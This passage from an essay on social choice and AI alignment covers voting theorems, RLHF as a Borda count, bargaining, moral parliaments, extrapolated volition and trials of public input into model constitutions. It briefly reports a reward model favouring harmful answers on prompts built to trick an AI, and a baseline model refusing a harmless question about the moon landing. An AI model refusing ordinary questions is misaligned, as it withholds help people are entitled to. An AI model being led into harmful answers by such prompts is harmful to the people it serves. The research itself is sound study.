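A wins under plurality, although 55 people prefer B to A and 55 prefer C to A. The result also depends on who can vote. If C's 20 supporters were too young to vote, A would also win the Borda count, by 90 points to C's 80, and both its head-to-head contests, but C would still win on summed scores. If each copy of an AI that favoured B had a vote, 11 copies would be enough for B to win under plurality.

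Now suppose A's supporters triple all their scores. A then wins on summed scores, by 1,350 to C's 1,255, while the other rules give the same results as before because nobody's ranking has changed. If A's supporters really do care three times as much, perhaps because they have a disease that the research could cure, only summing the scores takes this into account. But summing also lets them gain by exaggerating, since the ballots would be the same in either case.

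A limit of 10 points prevents tripling but not exaggeration. A's supporters could lower their score for C from 6 to 0, and A would then win by 450 to 445. B's supporters, who like C much better than A, could respond by raising their score for C from 7 to 10, and C would win again with 550. The scores would then depend partly on what people expect others to do.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

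Pairwise majorities gave a clear winner in this example, but they don't always. Baum gives the standard counterexample, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
| Z | C | A | B |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C and C beats A. Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the winner. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins. If B faces C first, A wins, and if A faces C first, B wins.

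The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is a symptom of a general problem. In its modern form, his theorem concerns rules that take a complete and consistent ranking of at least three options from each of a finite number of voters (two or more) and produce one complete and consistent ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
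2. If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
3. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Giving up any one of them makes a solution possible but has a drawback. The first is unnecessary if the options lie on a line and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Pairwise majorities then produce no cycles, and the favourite of the voter in the middle wins. The 100 people's views fit this pattern if the options are ordered A, C, B. The middle voter's favourite is C, so C wins. But the method can fail when people disagree along several dimensions, as they probably would about the uses of advanced AI.

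The Borda count does not meet the third condition, so its result can depend on which options are listed. Suppose someone adds a second medical project, almost identical to A, that everyone ranks just below A. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, A gets 190 points and C gets 175. A overtakes C although nobody has changed their mind about either, so whoever drafts the list has some control over the result.

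A group can also choose at random among options that beat one another in a cycle, instead of ranking them. In Condorcet's example, each option would have a one-third chance. This is fair to the three voters, but people may not accept a lottery over something as important as the use of a powerful AI.

Scores avoid the theorem because they supply more information than rankings, but people can exaggerate them. Some people also refuse to trade off certain values at all. Baum imagines one person who thinks nobody may pollute excessively and another who thinks nobody may restrict how people drive. Both views have infinite strength, so adding them up can't settle the dispute, and giving each the maximum score would misrepresent them.

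Some questions may not belong in a vote. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who wants their phone to block nude images. Letting other users outvote them would violate their autonomy. But the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even a minimal right to decide some matters for oneself can conflict with Arrow's second condition, on unanimous preferences.

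### Why no rule can guarantee honest votes

Arrow's theorem takes people's rankings as given. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, concerns whether voters will report them truthfully. It covers rules that pick a single winner, without using chance, for every possible combination of strict rankings. If at least three options can win, either one voter always gets their favourite among those options or the rule is open to manipulation, meaning that in at least one situation some voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

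C's 20 supporters prefer B to A, so if they all vote for B under plurality, B wins by 55 to 45. B's 35 supporters could instead vote for C, which they prefer to A. But if both groups switch at once, C gets 35 votes, B gets 20 and A wins with 45. The two groups face the kind of coordination problem that pooling was supposed to solve.

If one ballot is drawn at random and followed, voters have no reason to lie, because a ballot matters only when it decides the result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, known as random dictatorship, as its main example of a voting method for AI that nobody can manipulate. But the rule would give the 100 people an average total score of 496, compared with 715 if C were chosen, because it would pick A with a 45% chance, B with 35% and C with only 20%.

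The theorem doesn't establish how often manipulation will succeed. A voter usually needs a good idea of how the others will vote, and a wrong guess can backfire. If all of A's supporters ranked C last under the Borda count to hurt its chances, B, the option they like least, would win with 135 points. AI agents that predict other people's votes well would make such mistakes rarer.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities

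In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up preferences. It starts with choices involving risk. A person who scores A at 10, C at 6 and B at 0 should be indifferent between getting C for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. If a person's choices among gambles obey a few axioms of rational consistency, each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

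Suppose the choices of each member and of the group obey these axioms, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the group must then rank gambles by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If the group also favours any change that benefits someone and hurts nobody, the weights can all be positive.

The main objection is that the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Scores of 30, 18 and 0 describe the same choices as 10, 6 and 0, since the person is still indifferent between C and a 60% chance of A. Gambles therefore show how much someone cares about C compared with A and B, but not how much they care compared with another person. In the example, A wins if its supporters' utilities get more than about 2.5 times the weight of everyone else's. Giving everyone the same 0 to 10 scale just assumes an answer, because it treats someone with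 a mild interest in the result as having as much at stake as someone whose life depends on it.

Defenders can reply that people make rough comparisons all the time. Hardly anyone doubts that a broken leg is worse for one person than a stubbed toe is for another, and a pool could use such judgments to set its weights, though somebody would still have to make them. Multiplying utilities instead of adding them, as the Nash bargaining solution does, makes the scale irrelevant but requires a disagreement point, the outcome if the parties fail to agree.

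The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967. If two people need the only dose of a medicine and would benefit equally, the sum of their utilities is the same whether a doctor picks one of them or tosses a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, but under Harsanyi's axioms the group can't prefer it.

The faithful pool in the earlier model of moral public goods maximised a sum of utilities with these weights already set. Its managers would have had to decide how to set them before they could spend anything.

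### How AI companies already count votes

Developers already combine many people's preferences when they train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better response from each of many pairs. A separate reward model learns from these choices to score responses, and the developer trains the AI to produce responses with high scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this process a "hidden ballot box". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the people choosing are often contractors who don't represent the public.

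Reward models usually use the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person choosing between two responses with scores *r*₁ and *r*₂ picks the first with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)). Each response gets one score, as if all the choices came from a single person who sometimes makes mistakes.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when many people disagree, this procedure ranks responses by their Borda count. Fitting the model adjusts the scores until each response's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the responses that win most often get the highest scores. The proof assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, that data is unlimited, and that the model can assign any score to any response.

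If A, B and C were responses and the 100 people compared them, C would win 55% of its comparisons with A and 65% of those with B, for an average of 60%. A and B would average 45% each. The reward model would therefore put C first and score A and B equally, even though 55 people prefer B to A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show how this can hurt a minority. Suppose 80% of the students who use a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Reading about the grants lowers the utility of each of these students by 1 unit and raises that of each other student by 10. Among 100 students, mentioning the grants produces a total gain of 200 units and a total loss of 80, but most comparisons will favor answers that omit the grants, so the chatbot will learn to leave them out. Giving little weight to strong preferences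 can also protect people from a small group with extreme ones, however.

A reward model can also combine conflicting instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some comparisons rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time on prompts designed to trick an AI into giving one. They then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each response and judged responses by the low end of that range. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

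A set of scores can't represent a majority cycle, because at least one option must score highest or tie for first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that cycles become almost certain as the number of people making comparisons grows. That result must depend on how their opinions vary, since a million people who split in the same proportions as the 100 in the example would produce no cycle.

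### How much comparisons can miss

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility people lose because training uses comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

Their model gives each response a utility between 0 and 1 for each person. The number *β* describes how reliably people choose what they prefer. At *β* = 4, someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 98% of the time, but the choice is nearly random when the two utilities are close.

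Suppose, in an example based on their proof, that 17% of people value response A at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 83% value A at 0 and all the others at 0.1. At *β* = 4, the minority chooses A 98% of the time and the majority chooses it 40% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons overall, as does every other response. If each person makes only one comparison, no amount of such data can distinguish A from the others, even though its average utility is 0.17 and theirs is 0.083.

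Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below (*β*/2)(1 + *e*⁻ᵝ)/(1 − *e*⁻ᵝ) when there are many possible responses. At *β* = 4, this is about 2.1, so the trained model may provide less than half of the possible utility. Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that this matches maximal lotteries, a voting rule from the 1980s. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice this limit when *β* is large. That distortion can grow exponentially with *β* when training must also keep the model close to its original behaviour, as it normally does.

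These are worst cases, and real users may rarely come close to them. The title of a newer paper, listed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), calls RLHF "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

Developers can do better by giving different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, trained a system to use what it knows about a person's groups, such as their age or expertise, when choosing a response. They tested it on four coffees that 3,369 people had rated, using one simulated comparison from each person in the training data. For whichever group did worst, the average distortion (lower is better) was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everyone. Serving coffees at random scored 1.12, so the worst-served group did worse under Nash learning than under random choice. Coffee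 is an easy test, and the researchers chose the groups partly by judgment.

Personalisation would help a pool with only some of its decisions. If A, B and C were styles of chatbot, each of the 100 people could have their favourite, and the total score would be 1,000 instead of 715. But if the options are competing uses of one budget, someone still has to choose one or divide the money.

### Manipulating the count

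Since RLHF resembles a Borda count, the people who compare responses may have a reason to lie. Suppose 60 people rank three responses A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, A, C. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, A wins by 160 points to 140 when everyone is honest. If the 40 claim to like A least, A falls to 120 and B wins, although most people prefer A.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies training methods that limit what anyone can gain this way. One approach, the "Median-of-MLEs", estimates each person's preferences separately and uses the median. Suppose five people want a setting at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The average and the median are both 5. If the person who wants 8 asks for 100, the average jumps to 23.4 but the median stays at 5. The median is hard to manipulate because it doesn't depend on how far away the extreme answers are,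 but for the same reason it doesn't reflect strong preferences that are sincere.

Lying about preferences is only one way to manipulate a collective decision. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists others for each of the three choices. Designers can give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions or group voters to favour one side, as in gerrymandering. Outsiders can change the population. If an AI follows the values of everyone currently alive, a faction could get its way by killing its opponents.

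The operators of a pool could change the result of a vote without violence by using the pool's AI to persuade people before asking what they want. No voting rule could detect this, because the ballots would be sincere. A ban on all influence would go too far, because education changes people's values too. Baum argues that designers therefore need a standard for acceptable influence, which they can't derive from society's combined values because influence changes those values.

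Baum and Slavkovik conclude more generally that collective procedures move moral choices elsewhere but don't remove them. They consider an AI moderator deciding whether to delete the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. If the moderator counts the considerations in favour of each option, it keeps the photo, because the image is historically important and in the public domain. If any serious objection can veto an option, keeping and deleting the photo may both be unacceptable. The company could ask the public instead, but it would then have to decide whom to ask and how to count the answers. The developer may also hide those decisions inside a trained model, where they are hard to challenge.

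This is a good reason to make the rules public and open to revision, as Baum and Slavkovik recommend, but it doesn't show that an acceptable procedure is impossible. People who disagree about medicine, energy and education may still agree on how to settle such disputes, especially if the rule will cover many decisions and nobody knows which ones they will lose. Agreement is harder once the options are known, because the 45 people who want A would have good reason to insist on plurality and the other 55 to refuse it.

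## Bargaining, moral parliaments and extrapolated values

The 45 people who want medical research could influence how a pool is used without winning a vote. They could refuse to take part until the others offer them something better than no agreement. Bargaining theory is used to work out which deal people in that position should reach, without comparing how much different people care.

### The Nash bargaining solution

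The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two people who could gain by cooperating in more than one way. He took as given the utility each would get from every available agreement, including lotteries among agreements, and what each would get if they failed to agree. The second pair of payoffs is the disagreement point. He then assumed four things about the solution:

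1. No other available agreement is better for both people.
2. If their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
3. If they would choose an agreement from a long list, they would also choose it from a shorter list that still includes it.
4. Rescaling either person's utilities doesn't change the agreement.

The only rule that satisfies all four is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two people's gains, (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what they get under the agreement and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what they would get without one.

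To prove this, Nash set the disagreement point at zero and rescaled both people's utilities so that the agreement with the largest product gave each of them 1. No available agreement could then give them more than 2 in total, because mixing such an agreement with the first would give a product above 1. He then enclosed the available agreements in a larger symmetrical set where the total also never exceeds 2. By the first two assumptions, the solution for the larger set gives each person 1. By the third, this remains the solution when the extra agreements are removed.

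The same product works for more than two parties. In the example of the 100 people choosing between medical research (A), clean energy (B) and education (C), each option's supporters can be treated as one bargainer who gets nothing if talks fail. C gives the three groups 6, 7 and 10, for a product of 420. A and B each give at least one group nothing, so their products are 0. If A's supporters triple all their scores, C's product rises to 1,260 and A's stays at 0, so C still wins, although the same change made A win on summed scores.

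A group can still gain from other kinds of exaggeration. If A's supporters claimed that C was worth 1 to them when it was really worth 6, the largest product would come from a lottery with about a 26% chance of A and a 74% chance of C. Their true average payoff would rise from 6 to about 7. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that each person knows the other's preferences.

The rule also gives more to parties that start out stronger. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units of something like money, and one could secure 40 alone while the other could secure nothing. An agreement gains them another 60 units, which they split equally, so the first party gets 70 and the second gets 30. If neither could secure anything alone, each would get 50.

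A party can also do badly if it needs the first few units more urgently than later ones. Suppose neither party can secure anything alone, and the second party's utility is the square root of what it receives, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. Maximizing the product of their utilities then gives the first party about 67 units and the second about 33. The second party gets less because it has more to lose from holding out for a larger share.

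Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the third assumption with one under which a party never loses when the possibilities improve in its favour. Each party then gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the square-root example, the split becomes about 62 to 38. But the party that can secure 40 alone still gets 70, so changing the formula doesn't remove the influence of prior power.

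### When one body already holds the capability

The disagreement point can change the result completely. The table lists the payoffs for the supporters of A, B and C, in that order. The groups may split the budget or use a lottery.

| If the three groups fail to agree | Payoffs | Bargaining result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the pool | 0, 0, 0 | C |
| Each group controls a share of the budget proportional to its size | 5.7, 4.9, 3.4 | About 92% C and 8% A |
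| A's supporters run the machines and spend everything on A | 10, 0, 0 | A |
| B's and C's supporters suffer a disaster, but A's don't | 0, −100, −100 | A |

In the third row, A's supporters have no reason to bargain, because nothing the others can offer is worth more to them than 10. In the fourth row, A's supporters control nothing, but failure is much less bad for them than for the others. The product for A is then 10 × 100 × 100, or 100,000, compared with 70,620 for C.

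Nash's original model assumes that neither person can affect the other without consent, so it excludes some of what a powerful AI would make possible. Suppose the party that can secure 40 units alone can also threaten to leave the other 20 units worse off if talks fail. The split then moves from 70–30 to 80–20, even if nobody carries out the threat. The holder of a pool could make many such threats.

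If a bargaining solution is meant to predict the outcome, its fallback should be what would really happen without a deal. If one company or government already holds the capability, that probably means the holder does what it wants and everyone else gets very little. This fallback is unattractive as a standard of fairness, because a thief would deserve a larger share than an honest person. The members of a pool would do better to choose a fallback that doesn't depend on who is operating the machines, such as equal shares or leaving the machines idle.

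Both choices have problems. Leaving the machines idle gives great power to anyone who would like that outcome. If a fourth group preferred no AI to any of the three projects, as somebody among billions of people almost certainly would, no agreement would benefit everyone, and that group could block any deal. Equal shares would avoid this particular veto, but a holder who could take everything would have no selfish reason to accept them.

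### Which compromise people prefer

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the largest sum or the largest product. They asked online participants to imagine a health department choosing between three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups, and to pick the one they thought was the best compromise. The proposals would cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or add years to people's lives.

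In one example, a proposal saves the three groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, while another saves each of them $51. The first has the larger sum (203 compared with 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 compared with 10,201). The main set of scenarios used only the values 1, 51 and 101. The two rules disagreed in 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios.

Participants saw a bar chart, a three-dimensional chart, both or neither. The bar chart made sums easier to see, and the three-dimensional chart showed products as volumes. Each condition had 102 participants and produced 216 responses to scenarios where the rules disagreed. In the three conditions with charts, 67% to 76% of responses favoured the product and 11% to 18% favoured the sum. Without charts, 54% favoured the product and 17% the sum, and the rest chose a proposal that neither rule recommended.

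The figures without charts are less reliable, because many participants seem to have struggled with the numbers. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42% of participants without charts chose it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. With charts, at least 64% did. Participants who saw only the bar chart also strongly favoured the product, so the three-dimensional chart can't explain the result.

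To check whether participants were simply avoiding inequality, Moore and colleagues also compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for unequal outcomes. Participants favoured the product at every penalty for which the two rules disagreed, but at some penalties the rules never disagreed. The experiment therefore shows that the product matches people's choices well, but it can't show that they reason by multiplying, and the researchers don't claim that they do.

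This is good evidence against assuming that adding up utilities is the neutral way to compromise, but weaker evidence for using Nash bargaining to run a pool. The participants were all adults in the United States, and every group started from the same position. Nobody asked them whether a group that could secure 40 alone should receive 70. People who like the Nash product because it treats equally powerful groups equally might reject it once one group has more power.

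In the same paper, the two rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5%) from a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas. Even rare disagreements could matter if an AI made millions of such decisions. GPT-4 favoured the product more strongly than people did, but often did no better than chance on the main scenarios where both rules agreed, so it wasn't a dependable substitute for asking people. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) applies the idea of basing decisions on agreement to AI design. The earlier paper's experiment still needs to be repeated in other countries and with unequal groups.

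### The moral parliament

Bargaining could also help a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested imagining a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain across issues and vote, and the person follows their decisions. Someone who thinks egoism is 90% likely to be right and utilitarianism 10% might live selfishly but donate part of their income to reducing the risk of human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would give way on most issues to win the one they care about most.

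A pool could use the same system with real people in place of theories. It would need a voting rule that gives large groups a reason to bargain with small ones. Suppose one bloc has 80 delegates and another has 20, and they disagree on two motions. Winning the first is worth 10 to the large bloc and 1 to the small one, while winning the second is worth 1 to the large bloc and 10 to the small one. Under majority rule, the large bloc wins both motions and gets 11, so it has nothing to gain from a trade.

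In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) prefer "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 20% of the votes has a 20% chance of winning. Suppose two blocs, with 80% and 20% of the votes, oppose each other on two motions. Each bloc cares more about a different motion, and values winning that one at 10 and the other at 1. If they don't trade, the large bloc gets 8.8 on average and the small one gets 2.2. If each supports the other on the motion the other cares about more, both are certain to get 10.

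This differs from the random dictatorship considered earlier because the delegates bargain before they vote. Without a deal, the three groups would get average payoffs of 5.7, 4.9 and 3.4. Choosing C for certain gives them 6, 7 and 10, so all three groups gain. But the deal has to be binding, because a supporter of A who broke it would raise the chance of A by one percentage point and gain 0.04 on average. If enough of them did this, the deal would collapse.

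Dividing the money is another way to give every view due weight. According to *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant), philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like proportional splitting. If benefits rise in proportion to spending, splitting the 100 people's budget by group size gives the same average payoffs as the lottery, and everyone would again prefer C. If the first dollars spent on each project do the most good, splitting becomes more attractive.

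A lottery also gives an unpopular option some chance of winning. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the imaginary delegates believe that the lottery is real, while the option with the most votes actually wins. Real delegates would soon notice the trick, and a pool would then have to hold the lottery or lose the incentive to compromise. In a real lottery, a group with 1% of the votes could demand large concessions in return for not voting for something terrible, so the members would have to exclude some options before the bargaining started.

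A parliament does resist another kind of extremism. Each theory has a fixed number of delegates, even if every decision matters a billion times more under that theory than under the others, so its delegates must choose where to use their influence. In Newberry and Ord's example, a diner who is unsure about the ethics of eating animals chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Pork pie is the first choice of the largest bloc, with 40% of the delegates, but most of the others strongly object to it. Lentil curry probably wins because no bloc strongly objects to it.

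The more decisions the delegates consider at once, the more trades they can make. Delegates who consider one meal at a time can't give way on it in return for something next year, but a negotiation over every future decision is too complex for anyone to work out. A parliament that compares options in pairs can also end up ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, as can happen with majority voting.

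Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the delegates with a Nash product in which each theory's gain over a disagreement point is raised to the power of the theory's probability. This makes the method precise, but the bargaining is imaginary, so failed bargaining has no real outcome to use as that point, and someone has to choose one. They consider the worst available outcome for each theory, a lottery that picks each theory's top-ranked option with that theory's probability, and doing nothing. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximising expected moral value works better than bargaining, though they don't think the matter is clear-cut.

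Another objection is that a moral parliament undervalues information. Suppose someone thinks two moral theories are equally likely, and a study could reveal which is true. A compromise is worth 7 by either theory's standards, while following only the true theory is worth 10 by its standards. The person should be willing to give up as much as 3 for the study. But each delegate expects the study to give their theory an even chance of complete control or none, which is worth 5 on average. Since the compromise is worth 7, both delegates vote against the study.

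One remedy is to have each delegate predict the results as if its own theory were true. Both would then expect the study to prove them right and would give up as much as 3 for it. This works in a thought experiment, where the person can assign the delegates any beliefs. In a real pool, a group that feared losing support could block research into whether animals suffer, for example. The rules could exempt some research money from the bargaining, although the groups would then argue about what to study.

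### What people would want if they knew more

Every method so far starts with what people want now, but some of those wants may rest on mistakes. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that an AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because those choices may be wrong. He distinguishes aligning an AI with people's instructions, their intentions, their revealed preferences (the ones their choices imply) and their ideal preferences.

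The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a demanding version of the last idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would follow those wishes instead of people's present ones, acting where the extrapolated wishes agreed and holding back where they conflicted. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box B serves his wish better than doing what he asked.

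Idealisation could settle some disputes about a pool. If A's supporters learned that their medical project was bound to fail, they would lower their score for A to 0, and all 100 people would prefer C to A. But the supporters of A and B might disagree because one group cares more about patients alive today and the other about future generations, and learning more facts might not change this difference. People might also end up with different values depending on which arguments they heard first.

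So extrapolated wishes might not converge. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would hold back where they conflict, but doing nothing can favor one side. If one group wants to protect the climate and another doesn't, inaction gives the second group what it wants. The members would still need a rule for combining conflicting extrapolated wishes, and they would face the same choice between votes, sums and products.

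It is also unresolved whose values should count. Yudkowsky would start with everyone now alive, and animals and future people would count if the extrapolated wishes of the living gave them weight. Programmers would not have to decide how much each species matters, but any being left out at the start would depend on the kindness of those included. Gabriel similarly asks whether an AI that learns values from human behaviour should have sociopaths and fundamentalists in its data. Extrapolation might replace a cruel person's values with kind ones, but only if the designers had already decided that kindness was part of the ideal.

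Nobody can easily check the result either. If the AI reported that wiser people would want to abandon democracy, it might have found a moral insight, made an error or followed a bias that its makers had hidden in it. Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the outcome and veto it, but not change it. This could stop an obvious disaster, but the judge would have only today's understanding and might reject a real improvement. A committee would reduce the dependence on one person, but its members would also have only today's understanding. Operators who disagree with the public could also use the claim that people would want something else if they knew more as an excuse to ignore them.

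### Deep Democracy

John's proposal, which he calls Deep Democracy, gives people's own values a more direct role. It would align advanced AI with a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". John wants this process to respond to everything people care about, how many of them care and how much, whereas an ordinary vote records which of a few options someone prefers. He presents it as the next-best choice for people who can't align AI with their own values, who think doing so would be wrong, or who fear the race that would follow if everyone tried.

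Bargaining should appeal most to people who strongly hold uncommon values. Suppose 1% of people care mainly about wild animals' suffering, while many others want to spread nature to other planets. A majority vote could ignore the 1%. In a bargain, the others could agree to reduce suffering as they spread nature, in return for the minority's support on matters it cares less about.

Suppose that, by the minority's own standards, complete control of the future is worth 100 and majority rule is worth 0. If the minority has a 1% chance of winning a struggle for dictatorship, that gamble is worth 1. A bargain that guarantees it 1% of all resources avoids the risk and is also worth 1 if value rises in proportion to resources. Trade might raise the value of the bargain to 20 if the others lose little by treating animals well.

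John adds that some uses of resources may be vastly more valuable than others. When nobody knows which, giving every moral view a share of them makes it likely that at least some resources go to the best use. But the expected value is no higher than from a fair lottery for total control unless the parties can gain by trading, so the case for compromise depends heavily on those trades.

The appeal of a bargain also depends on how powerful each party already is. A company with a 30% chance of becoming dictator would prefer that gamble, worth 30, to a bargain worth 20, unless the struggle destroyed more than a third of the future's value. But the people most able to seize power may also expect to win with the least destruction, so Deep Democracy may appeal least to them, even though it most needs their agreement.

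A commenter on John's post objected that the proposal is underspecified and close to being good by definition. Few people would oppose a process that responded deeply to everyone's values, but any actual process would have to give up some desirable property. John mentions quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on an issue uses more of a voter's credits than the last, and bargaining theory, but the two can treat strong preferences differently. Deep Democracy can't both fully reflect how much one person cares compared with another and, like the Nash product, be unaffected by rescaling anyone's utilities.

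The commenter also argued that a democratic hegemon would still be a hegemon. Even a perfectly calculated compromise might be illegitimate if a single AI system enforced it, because people who rejected the procedure could not leave. The commenter thought a would-be ruler should consider giving up power, or never becoming a hegemon, before asking how to rule democratically. In the commenter's view, a ruler with reasonable values would already consult others and admit uncertainty, while one with terrible values would have little interest in Deep Democracy.

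Defenders can reply that many people value independence, so a process that reflects all their values would have to take it into account. Such a process might give each community resources and leave it alone, with collective decisions only on matters such as war and pollution. Communities would then get back much of what had been pooled. But the pool would still need an enforcer powerful enough to stop one community from attacking another, and the communities would need a way to stop that enforcer.

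## Trials of public input into how AI behaves

Any procedure for directing pooled AI capability would have to work with real participants and developers. The closest evidence comes from trials since 2023 in which AI companies asked members of the public how models should behave, and from experiments that used AI to help groups agree.

### From public statements to a trained model

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, trained what they believe was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the trial in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The trial built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution.

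A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because such people had given poor data in a pilot. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

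To choose among these, the researchers used software to sort the participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.765. One with 95% and 50% scores only 0.475, even if the first group is twice as large, so that 80% of all participants agree. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest qualifying score was about 0.72.

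*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares is stricter than a simple majority, but it protects only minorities large enough to influence a group's result. Suppose 5% of participants reject a statement that everyone else accepts, and those 5% all belong to one group that contains a third of the participants. That group's support is still 85%, so the statement scores 0.85 and goes into the constitution.

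The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote each as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public's version also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

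| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness score | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness score | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The scores in the last two rows come from people who compared the models' answers. The 22-point gap in harmlessness is small and barely statistically significant. It means raters would choose the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time. The public's model also showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

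The public's model matched Americans' political opinions 2 to 3 percentage points less well across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot. A pool that inferred its instructions from people's opinions could make the mistake of building AI that shares their views when they want it to be impartial.

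The trial did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, though resolving them would be most of the work if capability were pooled.

Anthropic adopted little of the result directly. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one of the public's clauses to train a model it later deployed. This was probably the clause on disability, since *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that Claude 3's constitution gained a principle on respect for disability rights.

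### Asking about particular answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people judged particular AI responses instead of general principles. OpenAI compared their judgments with its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking.

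A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends partly on the ranking model, which OpenAI had previously trained on data about human preferences and which had to interpret rules that readers could apply differently.

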